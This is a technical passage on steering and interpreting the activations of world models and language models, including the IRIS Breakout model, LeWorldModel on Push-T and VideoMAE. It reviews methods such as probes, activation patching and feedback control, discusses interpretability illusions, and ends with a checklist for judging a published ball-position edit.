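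Editing the ball's motion required a separate vector for each token. When Kneifl and colleagues added the same averaged vector to every token, the edit failed. Only 1–2% of the tokens are around the ball, but probes decode its motion more accurately from those tokens than from an average over the whole clip. A uniform vector therefore mostly changes tokens that have little to do with the ball.

A probe with separate weights for every token has a huge number of weights to fit from only 200 clips per scenario. It worked for left and right but not for the other quantities, so Kneifl and colleagues could not steer those. Editing only the tokens around the ball might help, but the program would have to predict where the ball will be while the video is still mostly noise.

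In V-JEPA 2, individual patches all over the frame encode the angle after the first third of the network, so editing only a few of them there would leave many copies unchanged. IRIS could have either problem, or both at different layers. But it has only sixteen tokens per frame, so fitting a vector for each and comparing edits to one token, a few, or all of them takes little compute.

### An arm that moves and a block that doesn't

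*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a small JEPA world model with 15 million parameters. A 12-layer encoder turns each frame into an embedding of 192 numbers, and a 6-layer predictor predicts the next embedding from recent embeddings and actions. Training also pushes the embeddings towards the same bell-shaped spread in every direction, which stops the encoder from mapping all frames to the same point.

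In the blog post *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, orikabeli describes trying to edit this model on Push-T, a simulated task in which a round arm pushes a T-shaped block. The experiment ran on a laptop and covered one model and one task, and the post gives no error bars. It is still useful because it compares several methods on the same frames and includes the failures.

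Each edit changed the encoder's activations, and small networks then estimated the arm's position, the block's position and the block's angle from the embedding. These readout networks had an $R^2$ of at least 0.984 on held-out frames. Selectivity is the intended change relative to all others, measured on ten fixed frames with the arm and block near the centre. An edit that shifts everything equally scores about 1. The post doesn't give the exact formula, so the scores are best for comparing methods within the experiment.

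Adding a ridge-regression direction moved the arm by 60 to 340 pixels, with larger edits moving it farther, and the decoded scene stayed coherent. Difference-of-means directions reached a selectivity of only about 2. This is the opposite of Karvonen's result in chess, and orikabeli guesses that the narrow embedding and the way the model was trained explain the difference.

A simpler explanation is that the arm and block positions are correlated. Suppose the encoder stores the two positions in separate coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The difference of means for the arm points along $(1, 0.5)$, because frames with the arm further right also tend to have the block further right. Adding this vector moves the block half as far as the arm, so the selectivity is 2. A ridge probe can separate the two coordinates, and its direction is close to $(1, 0)$.

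Activation patching, which here meant copying token activations from a frame with the arm further left, seemed not to work at first because the block was also at a different angle in that frame. Once the two frames had matching block angles, selectivity reached 5.49 for moving the arm left.

Interventions with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) failed. The first SAEs had 768 features and only 15,000 training activations. Of the five features that best predicted the block's vertical position, two mainly tracked it, while the other three mainly tracked its horizontal position or its distance from the arm. Removing these features changed other quantities more than the vertical position. Using larger dictionaries, changing several features at once and editing individual patches didn't help, even though some SAEs reconstructed the activations with an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99.

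The block could not be moved cleanly by any of the methods. Every edit that moved it sideways moved the arm almost as much.

### Whether the training data is to blame

According to the post, the encoder never had to learn to represent the arm and the block separately, because in Push-T the block moves only when the arm pushes it. If so, no edit to the trained model could separate them.

The first half of this is plausible, but the conclusion is too strong. Maes and colleagues found that a linear probe's estimates of the block's position have a correlation of 0.986 with its true position, slightly better than the 0.974 for the arm. Linear probes can therefore read the two positions separately from the embedding. An edit using the pseudo-inverse formula from the Othello experiments could then change the probe's estimate for the block without changing the estimate for the arm. The post doesn't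 report trying this. It is the obvious next experiment, though it might fail because the edited activation could be one the predictor has never received.

The encoder also processes one frame at a time, so its input shows which positions occur together but never shows the block moving. A long recording can contain many frames with the arm in the same place and the block in different places, even though the arm caused every movement. Patching between such frames would be another good test, like matching the block angles, which made the arm edit work.

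To test the explanation directly, orikabeli proposes placing the arm and block independently at random, fine-tuning the encoder on those frames as well, and repeating the edits. Liu and Chen have done something comparable with their two-disc model. They trained one version on ordinary trajectories, another that also saw trajectories with one velocity component changed, and a third that also saw both components of a disc change together. They then gave each version observations with both components changed:

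| Training data | Rollouts that met all criteria | Final error | Departure from additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trajectories | 88.1% | 0.179 | 0.858 |
| Plus single changes | 95.7% | 0.130 | 0.624 |
| Plus joint changes | 96.1% | 0.050 | 0.495 |

The last column measures how far the hidden state's response to the joint change is from the sum of its responses to the two single changes. Wider training data made the responses more additive, which should make edits easier to combine. But even the first version handled most joint changes, so a model can sometimes separate features that its training data never varied separately. Each version had only three training runs, and not all of them followed the trend.

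In Breakout, the ball and the paddle can each move without the other, so they should be easier to separate than the arm and the block. The score is more like the block because it changes only when a brick breaks, so an edit towards a higher score would probably also remove bricks.

Some features are nearly independent from the start. In V-JEPA 2, the directions for motion overlapped no more than random directions would with those for physical plausibility, and Alam found that the two were at right angles in VideoMAE.

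### Readable early, editable late

In the LeWorldModel experiment, a probe could already read the block's horizontal position with an $R^2$ of 0.73 after the first of the encoder's 12 layers, compared with about 0.20 in an untrained encoder. Yet edits were only about as selective as random ones through layer 9, and their selectivity jumped at layer 10.

One possible reason is that later layers undo early edits, as in Othello-GPT, where they restored an edited disc from unedited positions. LeWorldModel builds its embedding from a single summary token, which collects information from the image patches through attention. If an early edit misses some patches, later layers can still copy the old position from them. After an edit at layer 10, few layers remain that could do this.

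But a late edit is also close to where the readout networks measure, so it can change their readings without affecting anything else. The experiment can't rule this out because it edited only the encoder and left the predictor alone. It shows that an edit can change the description of the current frame, but not that the model then predicts a different future. Testing that would require giving the edited embedding to the predictor with a fixed action sequence and comparing the result with the prediction from a frame in which the arm really is in the new place.

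In the post, the probe-and-remove procedure also found about 21 directions for the arm's position before the probes failed. Adding one of them still moved the arm, so a high count is a poor reason to give up on a simple edit.

### A separability test for robot models

In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict whether steering will work before trying it. World action models predict video and robot actions together. Hong and colleagues steered three of them, Cosmos-Policy, DiT4DiT and LingBot-VA, to make the simulated robot cope with a turned camera, a displaced gripper or a noisy image.

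Their test compares activations from two groups of runs, such as runs with clean images and runs with noisy ones:

1. Average each run's activations over its tokens.
2. Subtract the noisy average from the clean one for each pair of runs, and find the three main directions in which these differences vary.
3. Describe every activation by three numbers, one for each direction.
4. Fit a plane that separates the groups as well as possible, and compute the average hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b))$, where $y_i$ is 1 for one group and −1 for the other.

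A point well on the correct side of the plane adds nothing to the loss. A point on the correct side but too close to the plane adds between 0 and 1, and a point on the wrong side adds more than 1. The average loss is 0 when the plane separates the points perfectly and about 1 when the plane is useless.

The restriction to three dimensions matters because activations have thousands of dimensions. With fewer runs than dimensions, a plane can almost always separate two groups of runs perfectly, even if the groups are random. In three dimensions, a plane that separates many runs is much less likely to do so by chance.

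Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT showed clear separation for several disturbances, and LingBot-VA showed little. The separating directions also varied between tasks, so Hong and colleagues grouped tasks that seemed to share them. These are the average success rates, in per cent:

| Model | Disturbance | No edit | Fixed addition | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy | Camera angle | 46.0 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
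| Cosmos-Policy | Gripper position | 61.3 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Cosmos-Policy | Image noise | 26.7 | 67.3 | 58.7 |
| DiT4DiT | Gripper position | 65.7 | 65.8 | 71.7 |
| DiT4DiT | Image noise | 15.6 | 43.3 | 48.9 |
| LingBot-VA | Camera angle | 48.0 | 41.0 | 51.0 |
| LingBot-VA | Gripper position | 72.0 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| LingBot-VA | Image noise | 59.0 | 38.0 | 56.0 |

Most of these figures have a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so gaps of less than about ten points could easily be chance. Steering clearly helped against image noise in the two models with good separation. It probably helped Cosmos-Policy with the other two disturbances, but only when it used feedback. In LingBot-VA, steering didn't clearly help with any of the disturbances, and fixed addition made performance on noisy images much worse.

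The separability test predicted this, and across individual tasks a lower loss also went with a larger improvement. But three models are very few, and they differ in more than separability. LingBot-VA handled noise much better to begin with, so it had less room to improve. Hong and colleagues also reused the task groups from Cosmos-Policy for LingBot-VA, where no groups stood out, and those groups may not suit it.

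Kneifl and colleagues found a different warning sign in Open-Sora, the hardest of their three models to steer. Its probes worked poorly on changed scenes, for example with a soda can instead of a ball, when they adjusted only the scale and offset of each probe's output. The median $R^2$ dropped from 0.84 to 0.30 for Open-Sora but stayed at 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX.

Both tests would take little compute on IRIS. One would compare frames with the ball on the left and on the right in three dimensions. The other would train a ball probe on frames with a nearly full wall of bricks and test it on frames with few bricks left. If either fails, a single vector for all frames is unlikely to work.

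### Fixed additions and feedback

A good direction can still fail at the wrong strength. With Cosmos-Policy and noisy images, Hong and colleagues tried fixed additions of different strengths on the same five tasks:

| Strength | 0 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (%) | 26.6 | 50.8 | 52.6 | 67.4 | 32.6 | 0 |

Doubling the best strength made the robot fail every time. The 67% for fixed addition in the earlier table is the best result from this sweep, so it is probably somewhat higher than it would be on new tasks. Someone who tried only 0.2 would conclude that the direction was useless.

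A fixed addition ignores how strong the feature already is. Feedback measures it first. At each block, Hong and colleagues' controller computes the activation's component $s$ along the feature direction, compares it with a target $s^*$, and adds a correction in proportion to the gap. In one dimension, the correction is

$$u = K(s^* - s)$$

where $K$ is the gain. With a target of 4 and a gain of 0.5, feedback compares with a fixed addition of 1.5 as follows:

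| Current value | Feedback adds | Result | Result of fixed +1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3.8 | +0.1 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| 6 | −1 | 5 | 7.5 |

A gain of 1 reaches the target in one step, which is the "set to a value" edit from the section on single predictions. A smaller gain spreads the change over several blocks. For example, with a gain of 0.5 and a target of 4, a feature that starts at 1 goes to 2.5, then 3.25, then 3.625, if the blocks themselves don't change the feature.

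The real controller works in 64 dimensions. It approximates each block as a linear map, then computes its own gains by minimising a weighted sum of the squared distance from the target and the squared size of the corrections, added up over all the blocks. This method is called a linear quadratic regulator. The linear maps come from the network's derivatives, which a program can compute in advance and reuse on similar inputs.

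When blocks push the feature back, a correction proportional to the gap cannot fully close it, because the correction shrinks with the gap until it only cancels the push. If every block lowers the value by 0.5 in the example above, the value settles at 3.5 after each correction instead of 4. A higher gain leaves a smaller gap but can make the value swing around the target. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem for language models and adds two terms to the correction. One grows with the sum of past gaps, which removes the lasting error, and the other responds to how fast the gap is changing, which limits the overshoot.

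Feedback can't correct a bad direction, because it brings whatever value it measures to the target, even if that value doesn't track the feature. In LingBot-VA, feedback mainly avoided the damage that fixed additions caused. Feedback isn't always better even with a good direction, since fixed addition did at least as well on Cosmos-Policy with noisy images. Hong and colleagues suggest that fixed addition was enough there because the feature was so cleanly separated.

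### Edits that work in one direction only

Some edits can lower a feature but not raise it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) steered robot models by setting selected MLP neurons to a fixed value, using a forward hook in one of the models. Setting the neurons associated with "low" made a real robot arm lift a toy less high, and setting those for "slow" made it plan slower movements. Setting the neurons for "high" and "fast" gave about the same result as no edit.

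Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already represent its normal movements as high and fast. In their simulated tests, "fast" produced 28% more movement on average than "slow", but that could happen even if only "slow" had worked. Similarly, in Breakout, a ball next to the right wall can't move further right, however good the steering direction is.

### A checklist for the Breakout ball

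The table assumes that the hook and the redrawn ball both work.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The ball probe reports the new position, but the decoded ball stays put | The model doesn't use this direction, or later layers use unedited copies | Patch in the whole activation from the run with the redrawn ball. If the ball moves, the direction was wrong; if not, try more positions or layers |
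| The edit moves one ball probe but not another trained on different episodes | Too few frames to fix the probe's weights | Add the difference of means, from frames with similar paddle positions |
| The paddle moves with the ball | The two positions are correlated in the labelled frames, or the model stores them together | Keep the paddle's reading fixed with the pseudo-inverse formula, or patch from a frame with the same paddle position |
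| One vector added at every position has no effect | Only a few tokens carry the position, or each needs a different vector | Fit and add a separate vector for each cell |
| Probes work at an early layer, but edits there do nothing | Later layers restore the old position from elsewhere | Repeat the edit at later layers, and check the decoded frame instead of a nearby probe |
| Weak edits do nothing and slightly stronger ones ruin the picture | The fixed strength suits few of the frames | Set the probe's reading to a target, or use feedback with a small gain |
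| The ball moves left but not right | The ball is already near the edge of its range | Start from frames with the ball on the left |
| The edit works with many bricks but not with few | The direction depends on the scene | Test the probe across both kinds of frame, then fit a direction for each |

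## Testing what an edit shows

Suppose an edit to IRIS works, and the next frame shows the ball further right. This result could support any of three claims, each stronger than the last:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Breakout test |
|---|---|---|
| The edit changes the output | Two runs that differ only in the edit | The decoded frame changes |
| The edited direction carries the feature | Other directions of equal length fail, and an edit of natural size succeeds | Random vectors leave the ball in place, and the edit is no larger than the change from redrawing the ball |
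| The model computes its next state from the edited value | The same edit has different consequences when the next event differs | The ball continues from its new place at its old velocity, and bounces if a wall is there |

Zhang's edit of IRIS supports only the claim that the output changes, because KL divergence doesn't show where the ball went.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) draws a similar distinction for language models. One of its tasks works like a small game with known rules, so every edit to the game's state has one correct consequence.

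### Writing a value into a register

In this game, the model reads a starting state and a list of moves, then writes the state after each move. A state consists of one of four regions and one of two phases. The order of the moves doesn't affect the final region, but it can affect the phase, so the model has to track the phase after each move. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on two versions of the game, $Q_8$ and $D_8$, which have different rules for the phase.

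They then edited the layer 12 residual stream at the token that gives the current phase. The edit added the difference between the average activations for the two phases, restricted to 16 directions. The text still showed the old phase. If the model computes from the edited value, it should apply the next move to the new phase and write the result.

It did so in 80% of test cases in $Q_8$ and 91% in $D_8$, compared with about 2% for edits in 16 random directions. Two further tests checked whether the edit supplied a state or just an answer:

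- Shih and colleagues kept the edited state and changed the next move. The model's prediction matched the actual move more often than the alternative, by 57 percentage points in $Q_8$ and 68 in $D_8$.
- They copied the new phase from a real run in which the next phase was different from the correct one here. The model followed the current move in 80% of cases in $Q_8$ and 90% in $D_8$, and otherwise repeated what came next in the other run.

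A probe could not have predicted this result. The edited token is the letter for the phase, so a probe could read the phase perfectly both before fine-tuning and in a model that had learned to give only final answers. In both models, the edit left the next phase at chance. Only the model that had learned to write out every state used the edited value. Mistral-7B, trained the same way, used it in 93% of cases in $Q_8$ and 94% in $D_8$.

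The effect also lasted when the model generated its own list of states. In $D_8$, the model followed the edited phase in about 86% of cases at each of the next three states. The result for $Q_8$ was less clear. The first prediction after the edit was right in 66% of cases, below the 70% pass mark Shih and colleagues had set in advance.

A very similar test is possible in IRIS. A hook can change the ball's position in the activations for frame 5 while that frame's tokens still show the old position. The test uses two recordings in which the ball is in the same place at frame 5 but moving left in the first and right in the second. If IRIS computes frame 6 from the edited position, the same edit should put the ball to the left of that position in the first recording and to the right of it in the second. An edit that only makes one particular "ball" token more likely would tend to produce the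 same picture in both.

### Steering vectors far larger than natural changes

Shih and colleagues also tested function vectors, which steer a language model towards a task such as translation. Each vector is an average of the outputs of a few attention heads on prompts with correct examples of the task. They wanted to know whether adding a function vector recreates the activation the model normally has when it performs the task.

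The experiment started from prompts whose examples had wrong answers, and measured how far each edit moved the model towards the right answer. An edit that scores 1 has the same effect as copying the final token's activation from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one.

| Edit | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt activation, one layer only | 0.01 | −0.02 |
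| Function vector at its tuned strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Another task's vector, equal length | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random vector, equal length | 0.18 | −0.32 |

At their tuned strengths, the vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Qwen, even another task's vector worked at that length, so the experiment shows little more than control of the output. In Llama, the direction clearly mattered, but an edit of natural size failed.

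In a related test, Shih and colleagues added a vector and subtracted it some layers later. The task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network. This suggests that the model did not quickly convert the vector into a separate, lasting record of the task.

These results don't rule out a natural task representation elsewhere. The one-layer copy replaced only the final token's activation, and the study used one task and layer per model, chosen because steering worked there.

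For Breakout, redrawing the ball gives a direct measure of how much the activations naturally change when the ball moves. If $x_5$ and $x_5^*$ are the activations before and after the redrawing, the ratio $\lVert v \rVert / \lVert x_5^* - x_5 \rVert$, measured at the same position, compares the size of the edit with that natural change. A ratio near 1 is reassuring. At 50, the edit may still move the ball, but the edited activations probably don't represent the moved ball the way IRIS normally does.

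### A circular readout in VideoMAE

Alam tried to control what the video model VideoMAE treats as physically possible, without changing its weights. Earlier work had found that probes could detect physical plausibility in the model's middle layers, but had not shown whether editing those layers would change what the model treats as possible. VideoMAE has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, and was trained to fill in hidden patches of video. Half of the test clips show something impossible, such as an object vanishing or passing through another. The best probe, at layer 5, classified 70.1% of clips correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

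Alam added this probe's direction to the activations and then used the same probe to measure the effect. Let $f$ be the average of layer 5's token vectors. The probe computes a score $s = w \cdot f + b$, where a higher score means "impossible", and the steering direction is $v = w / \lVert w \rVert$. Adding $\alpha v$ to every token also adds it to the average, so the new score is

$$s' = w \cdot (f + \alpha v) + b = s + \alpha \frac{w \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert} = s + \alpha \lVert w \rVert$$

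A positive $\alpha$ therefore raises the score of every clip and a negative one lowers it, whatever $w$ represents. A probe trained on random labels would pass the same test. Alam also reports that the activations moved along $v$, with a cosine of 1.000, but this follows from adding $\alpha v$.

To locate the effect, Alam then applied the edit at one layer at a time, with $\alpha = 10$. Editing any single layer from 0 to 5 changed the classification of 25% of clips, while editing any single layer from 6 to 11 changed 0%. Alam concludes that the effect is localised to layers 0 to 5.

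The zeros are not evidence for this. VideoMAE computes layer 5 before layers 6 to 11, so an edit at any of those later layers doesn't change $f$, and $s' = s$. If the probe had been at layer 8, the zeros would have started at layer 9.

The results for the earlier layers are nearly as automatic. After an edit at layers 0 to 4, the residual stream carries $\alpha v$ forward to layer 5. The score changes by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert$ plus whatever the blocks in between add, so it rises unless those blocks cancel the edit. We also can't use the value of 0.25 to rank the layers, because it is the maximum possible. The probe classified about 75% of the clips as impossible before the edit, so only 25% could change.

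A readout trained separately on a later layer, such as layer 11, would be a better test because edits at layers 0 to 10 could all affect it. The experimenter should train it on different clips and freeze it before making any edits. The residual stream still carries $\alpha v$ to layer 11, so the readout could change even if no later block responds to the edit. Subtracting $\alpha v$ just before the readout leaves only the later blocks' response, which the experimenter can compare with their response to random vectors.

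The decoder's output would be more convincing evidence. For example, an experimenter could hide the patches where an object should emerge from behind a screen, edit the activations towards "impossible", and look at what VideoMAE fills in. The dataset pairs each possible clip with an impossible one, so the experimenter could compare the result with a real picture. Alam proposes decoding the edited activations as future work. In Breakout, the equivalent evidence is the ball's position in the decoded frame.

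### Activations the model never produces

An edit can also succeed by moving the activation somewhere that no real input would take it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a small example. A network receives an activation $h$ of four numbers and computes three units, where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ turns negative values into zero:

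$$u_1 = [0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5]_+, \quad u_2 = [h_2 - 0.5]_+, \quad u_3 = [h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4]_+$$

It answers "A" if the units add up to more than zero. There are two natural activations for A and two for B, and the edit adds the difference of their means, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to each B:

| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
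| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer to A. The first does so through $u_3$, which is zero for every natural activation, so it doesn't show how the network normally recognises an A. Averages can be unnatural too. The mean of the two A activations is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, and its sum is 0, so the network doesn't classify it as A.

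Grant and colleagues tested three common ways of editing activations in language models: adding a difference of means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching a learned subspace. All three produced activations that were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was. This difference can be harmless, since the unusual part may not affect later layers. But an edit that looks harmless in one context can be harmful in another, so they recommend reporting the distance and testing the edit in varied contexts.

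They measure distance in several ways. Earth mover's distance is the least total movement needed to turn one set of activations into another. Other measures ask how far an activation lies from a flat surface fitted through its natural neighbours, or how well a mixture of those neighbours can reproduce it. For a single IRIS edit, the distance to the nearest natural activations is a simple start:

```python
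from sklearn.neighbors import NearestNeighbors

# each row is one x_5 vector, all from the same token position
nn = NearestNeighbors(n_neighbors=10).fit(ordinary_play)

def distance(x):
    return nn.kneighbors(x)[0].mean(axis=1)

natural = distance(other_episodes)          # unedited
share = (distance(edited)[:, None] > natural).mean(axis=1)
```

A `share` of 0.5 means an edited activation is about as unusual as a typical unedited one. At 0.99, it is further from ordinary play than 99% of unedited activations. Activations from runs with the redrawn ball should go through the same calculation, because a ball whose position doesn't fit its earlier path may produce unusual activations even when none are edited.

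If only the hook's edit is far from natural activations, the next test is whether the ball still moves when the edit is weaker or spread over more positions. For learned subspaces, training can include a penalty for unnatural activations. In an artificial task, Grant and colleagues replaced the usual training objective with one that only keeps activations close to natural examples. This reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the edits still worked in over 99% of cases.

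### A patch that wakes a dormant pathway

A small distance doesn't prove that the edit uses the normal computation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes an "interpretability illusion" that can arise from patching only one direction of an activation.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to the output through three hidden units. The hidden activation is $h = (x, 0, x)$ and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Only unit 3 carries the input to the output, because unit 1 varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero.

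Now suppose the input is 1, so $h = (1, 0, 1)$, and we patch in the component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run with input 5. The result is

$$h' = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)$$

and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch appears to have found where the network stores its input, but unit 3 still holds 1. The difference in unit 1 between the runs has activated unit 2, which the network never normally uses.

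Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Each sentence in the task names two people, repeats one of the names, and stops just before the other. If Mary and John go shopping and John hands over some milk, for example, the model should name Mary as the recipient. They trained a direction in the hidden activations of one MLP so that patching it would switch the model to the other name. These activations have 3,072 numbers, which the MLP's last layer reduces to 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions can't affect the MLP's output. To test for the illusion, they removed the part of the trained direction made up of these and patched along the rest.

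| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, ineffective part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, ineffective part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

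The MLP direction lost most of its effect, while the residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its own. Makelov and colleagues therefore treat the MLP direction as an illusion and the residual-stream direction as faithful.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of the method used to train these directions, published a response in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They accept that the geometry is common but reject the word "illusion", because real representations often vary in directions that the next layer ignores. They also argue that the test would reject unit 3 in the small network. Unit 3's direction is $(0, 0, 1)$. Removing the ineffective part left $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along this gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

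That calculation depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. Scaling it back to length 1, as in any patch of a one-dimensional subspace, gives an output of 5, and unit 3 passes. But the supposedly illusory direction then passes too, because the network has only one output and both directions have the same effective part. We therefore can't tell from this small network whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues say the distinction is artificial there.

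The reply's objections to the experiments are stronger. Wu and colleagues regard switching 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, because the same method often switches a much higher share elsewhere. Makelov and colleagues consider a partial shift important because several components may each contribute to the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that training may only have produced a direction that returns one answer, and that it needs testing on facts outside its training data.

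*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, November 2026) makes the dispute measurable by comparing each learned patch with a patch of the whole activation at the same place, which requires no training. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. So if one part has a larger effect than the whole, the remaining parts must together move the output in the opposite direction.

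Methods that reward a larger effect tend to select such directions. In fourteen language models, changing the training objective from "make the target answer as likely as possible" to "match the effect of the whole input" removed most of the excess effect at the last state before the output. Inside the network, learned patches sometimes changed the output at places where copying the whole activation had no significant effect, mostly through attention. A patch along one direction is never larger than the natural difference between the two runs, so even an edit of natural size can open a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

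The comparison flags the MLP direction, with 46.7% against −8% for the whole activation. But it also flags the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, and it misses the small network, where both patches give exactly 5. The comparison measures how much of an effect the network itself produces at a given place, but it can't show that a direction represents the intended feature.

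In IRIS, an edit is most likely to mislead when its direction was trained to change the output, particularly inside the MLPs. Each MLP reduces 1,024 hidden numbers to 256, so at least 768 independent hidden directions have no effect on its output. The reference for any learned ball direction is a patch that replaces the whole activation, at the same layer and positions, with the one from the run with the redrawn ball. A learned direction that moves the ball further than this patch does isn't better evidence that IRIS stores the ball's position there.

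### Components that compensate for an ablation

An ablation can have the opposite fault and make an important component look useless. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by McGrath and colleagues that some components of large language models are normally inactive but take over when another component is ablated.

Suppose attention head A adds 2 to the logit for the correct token, and a later head B adds nothing. When A is ablated, B adds 1.6, so the logit falls by only 0.4. If B is instead held at its output from the unedited run, the logit falls by the full 2.

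In IRIS, a program can measure a component's direct contribution by saving the outputs of the later attention and MLP modules in an unedited run, then returning those outputs from hooks during the ablation. This leaves out any effect the component normally has through the later modules, so the ordinary ablation is still necessary. If the two results differ greatly, the later modules are either compensating for the ablation or passing its effect on.

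Ablating components in groups also helps. In their game, Shih and colleagues measured how much more often the model followed the edited state than the original one, and removed attention links that carry the phase to the next prediction. In $D_8$, removing a link at layer 23 alone lowered this measure by 0.07, but removing the same link after three others lowered the measure by 0.26. Testing the links only one at a time would have made this one look unimportant. Ablating them together reveals its importance, whether the other links become more active to compensate or simply carry the same information.

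Removing a large enough group of parts will damage almost any model, so the result should be compared with removing random groups of the same size. Removing all four links lowered the measure by 0.53, while removing random sets of four lowered it by a median of 0.06. IRIS has only 40 attention heads, so testing all 780 pairs is practical. Replacing a head's output with its output from another game is better than replacing it with zero, which the head may never produce.

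### Judging a published Breakout edit

1. Check what measured the effect. The ball's position in the decoded frame is good evidence. A KL divergence or a reading from the probe that supplied the direction is not.
2. Check that the test could have given a different result. The edit must come before the readout, and the ball needs room to move in either direction.
3. Look for paired runs that share their actions and random numbers, and for random vectors of equal length. The paddle, score and bricks should change only where the moved ball would change them.
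4. Compare the edit's size with the change from redrawing the ball, and its distance from ordinary activations with that of unedited frames.
5. If the direction was trained to move the ball, compare its effect with copying the whole activation from the redrawn run. The test games should not have been part of the training.
6. Before accepting that IRIS computes from the edited position, look for the same edit in different situations. The ball should keep its own velocity, bounce off a wall, and hit or miss the paddle depending on where the paddle is.
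7. If the study says that a component doesn't matter, check whether it also ablated that component together with others, or held the later modules fixed.
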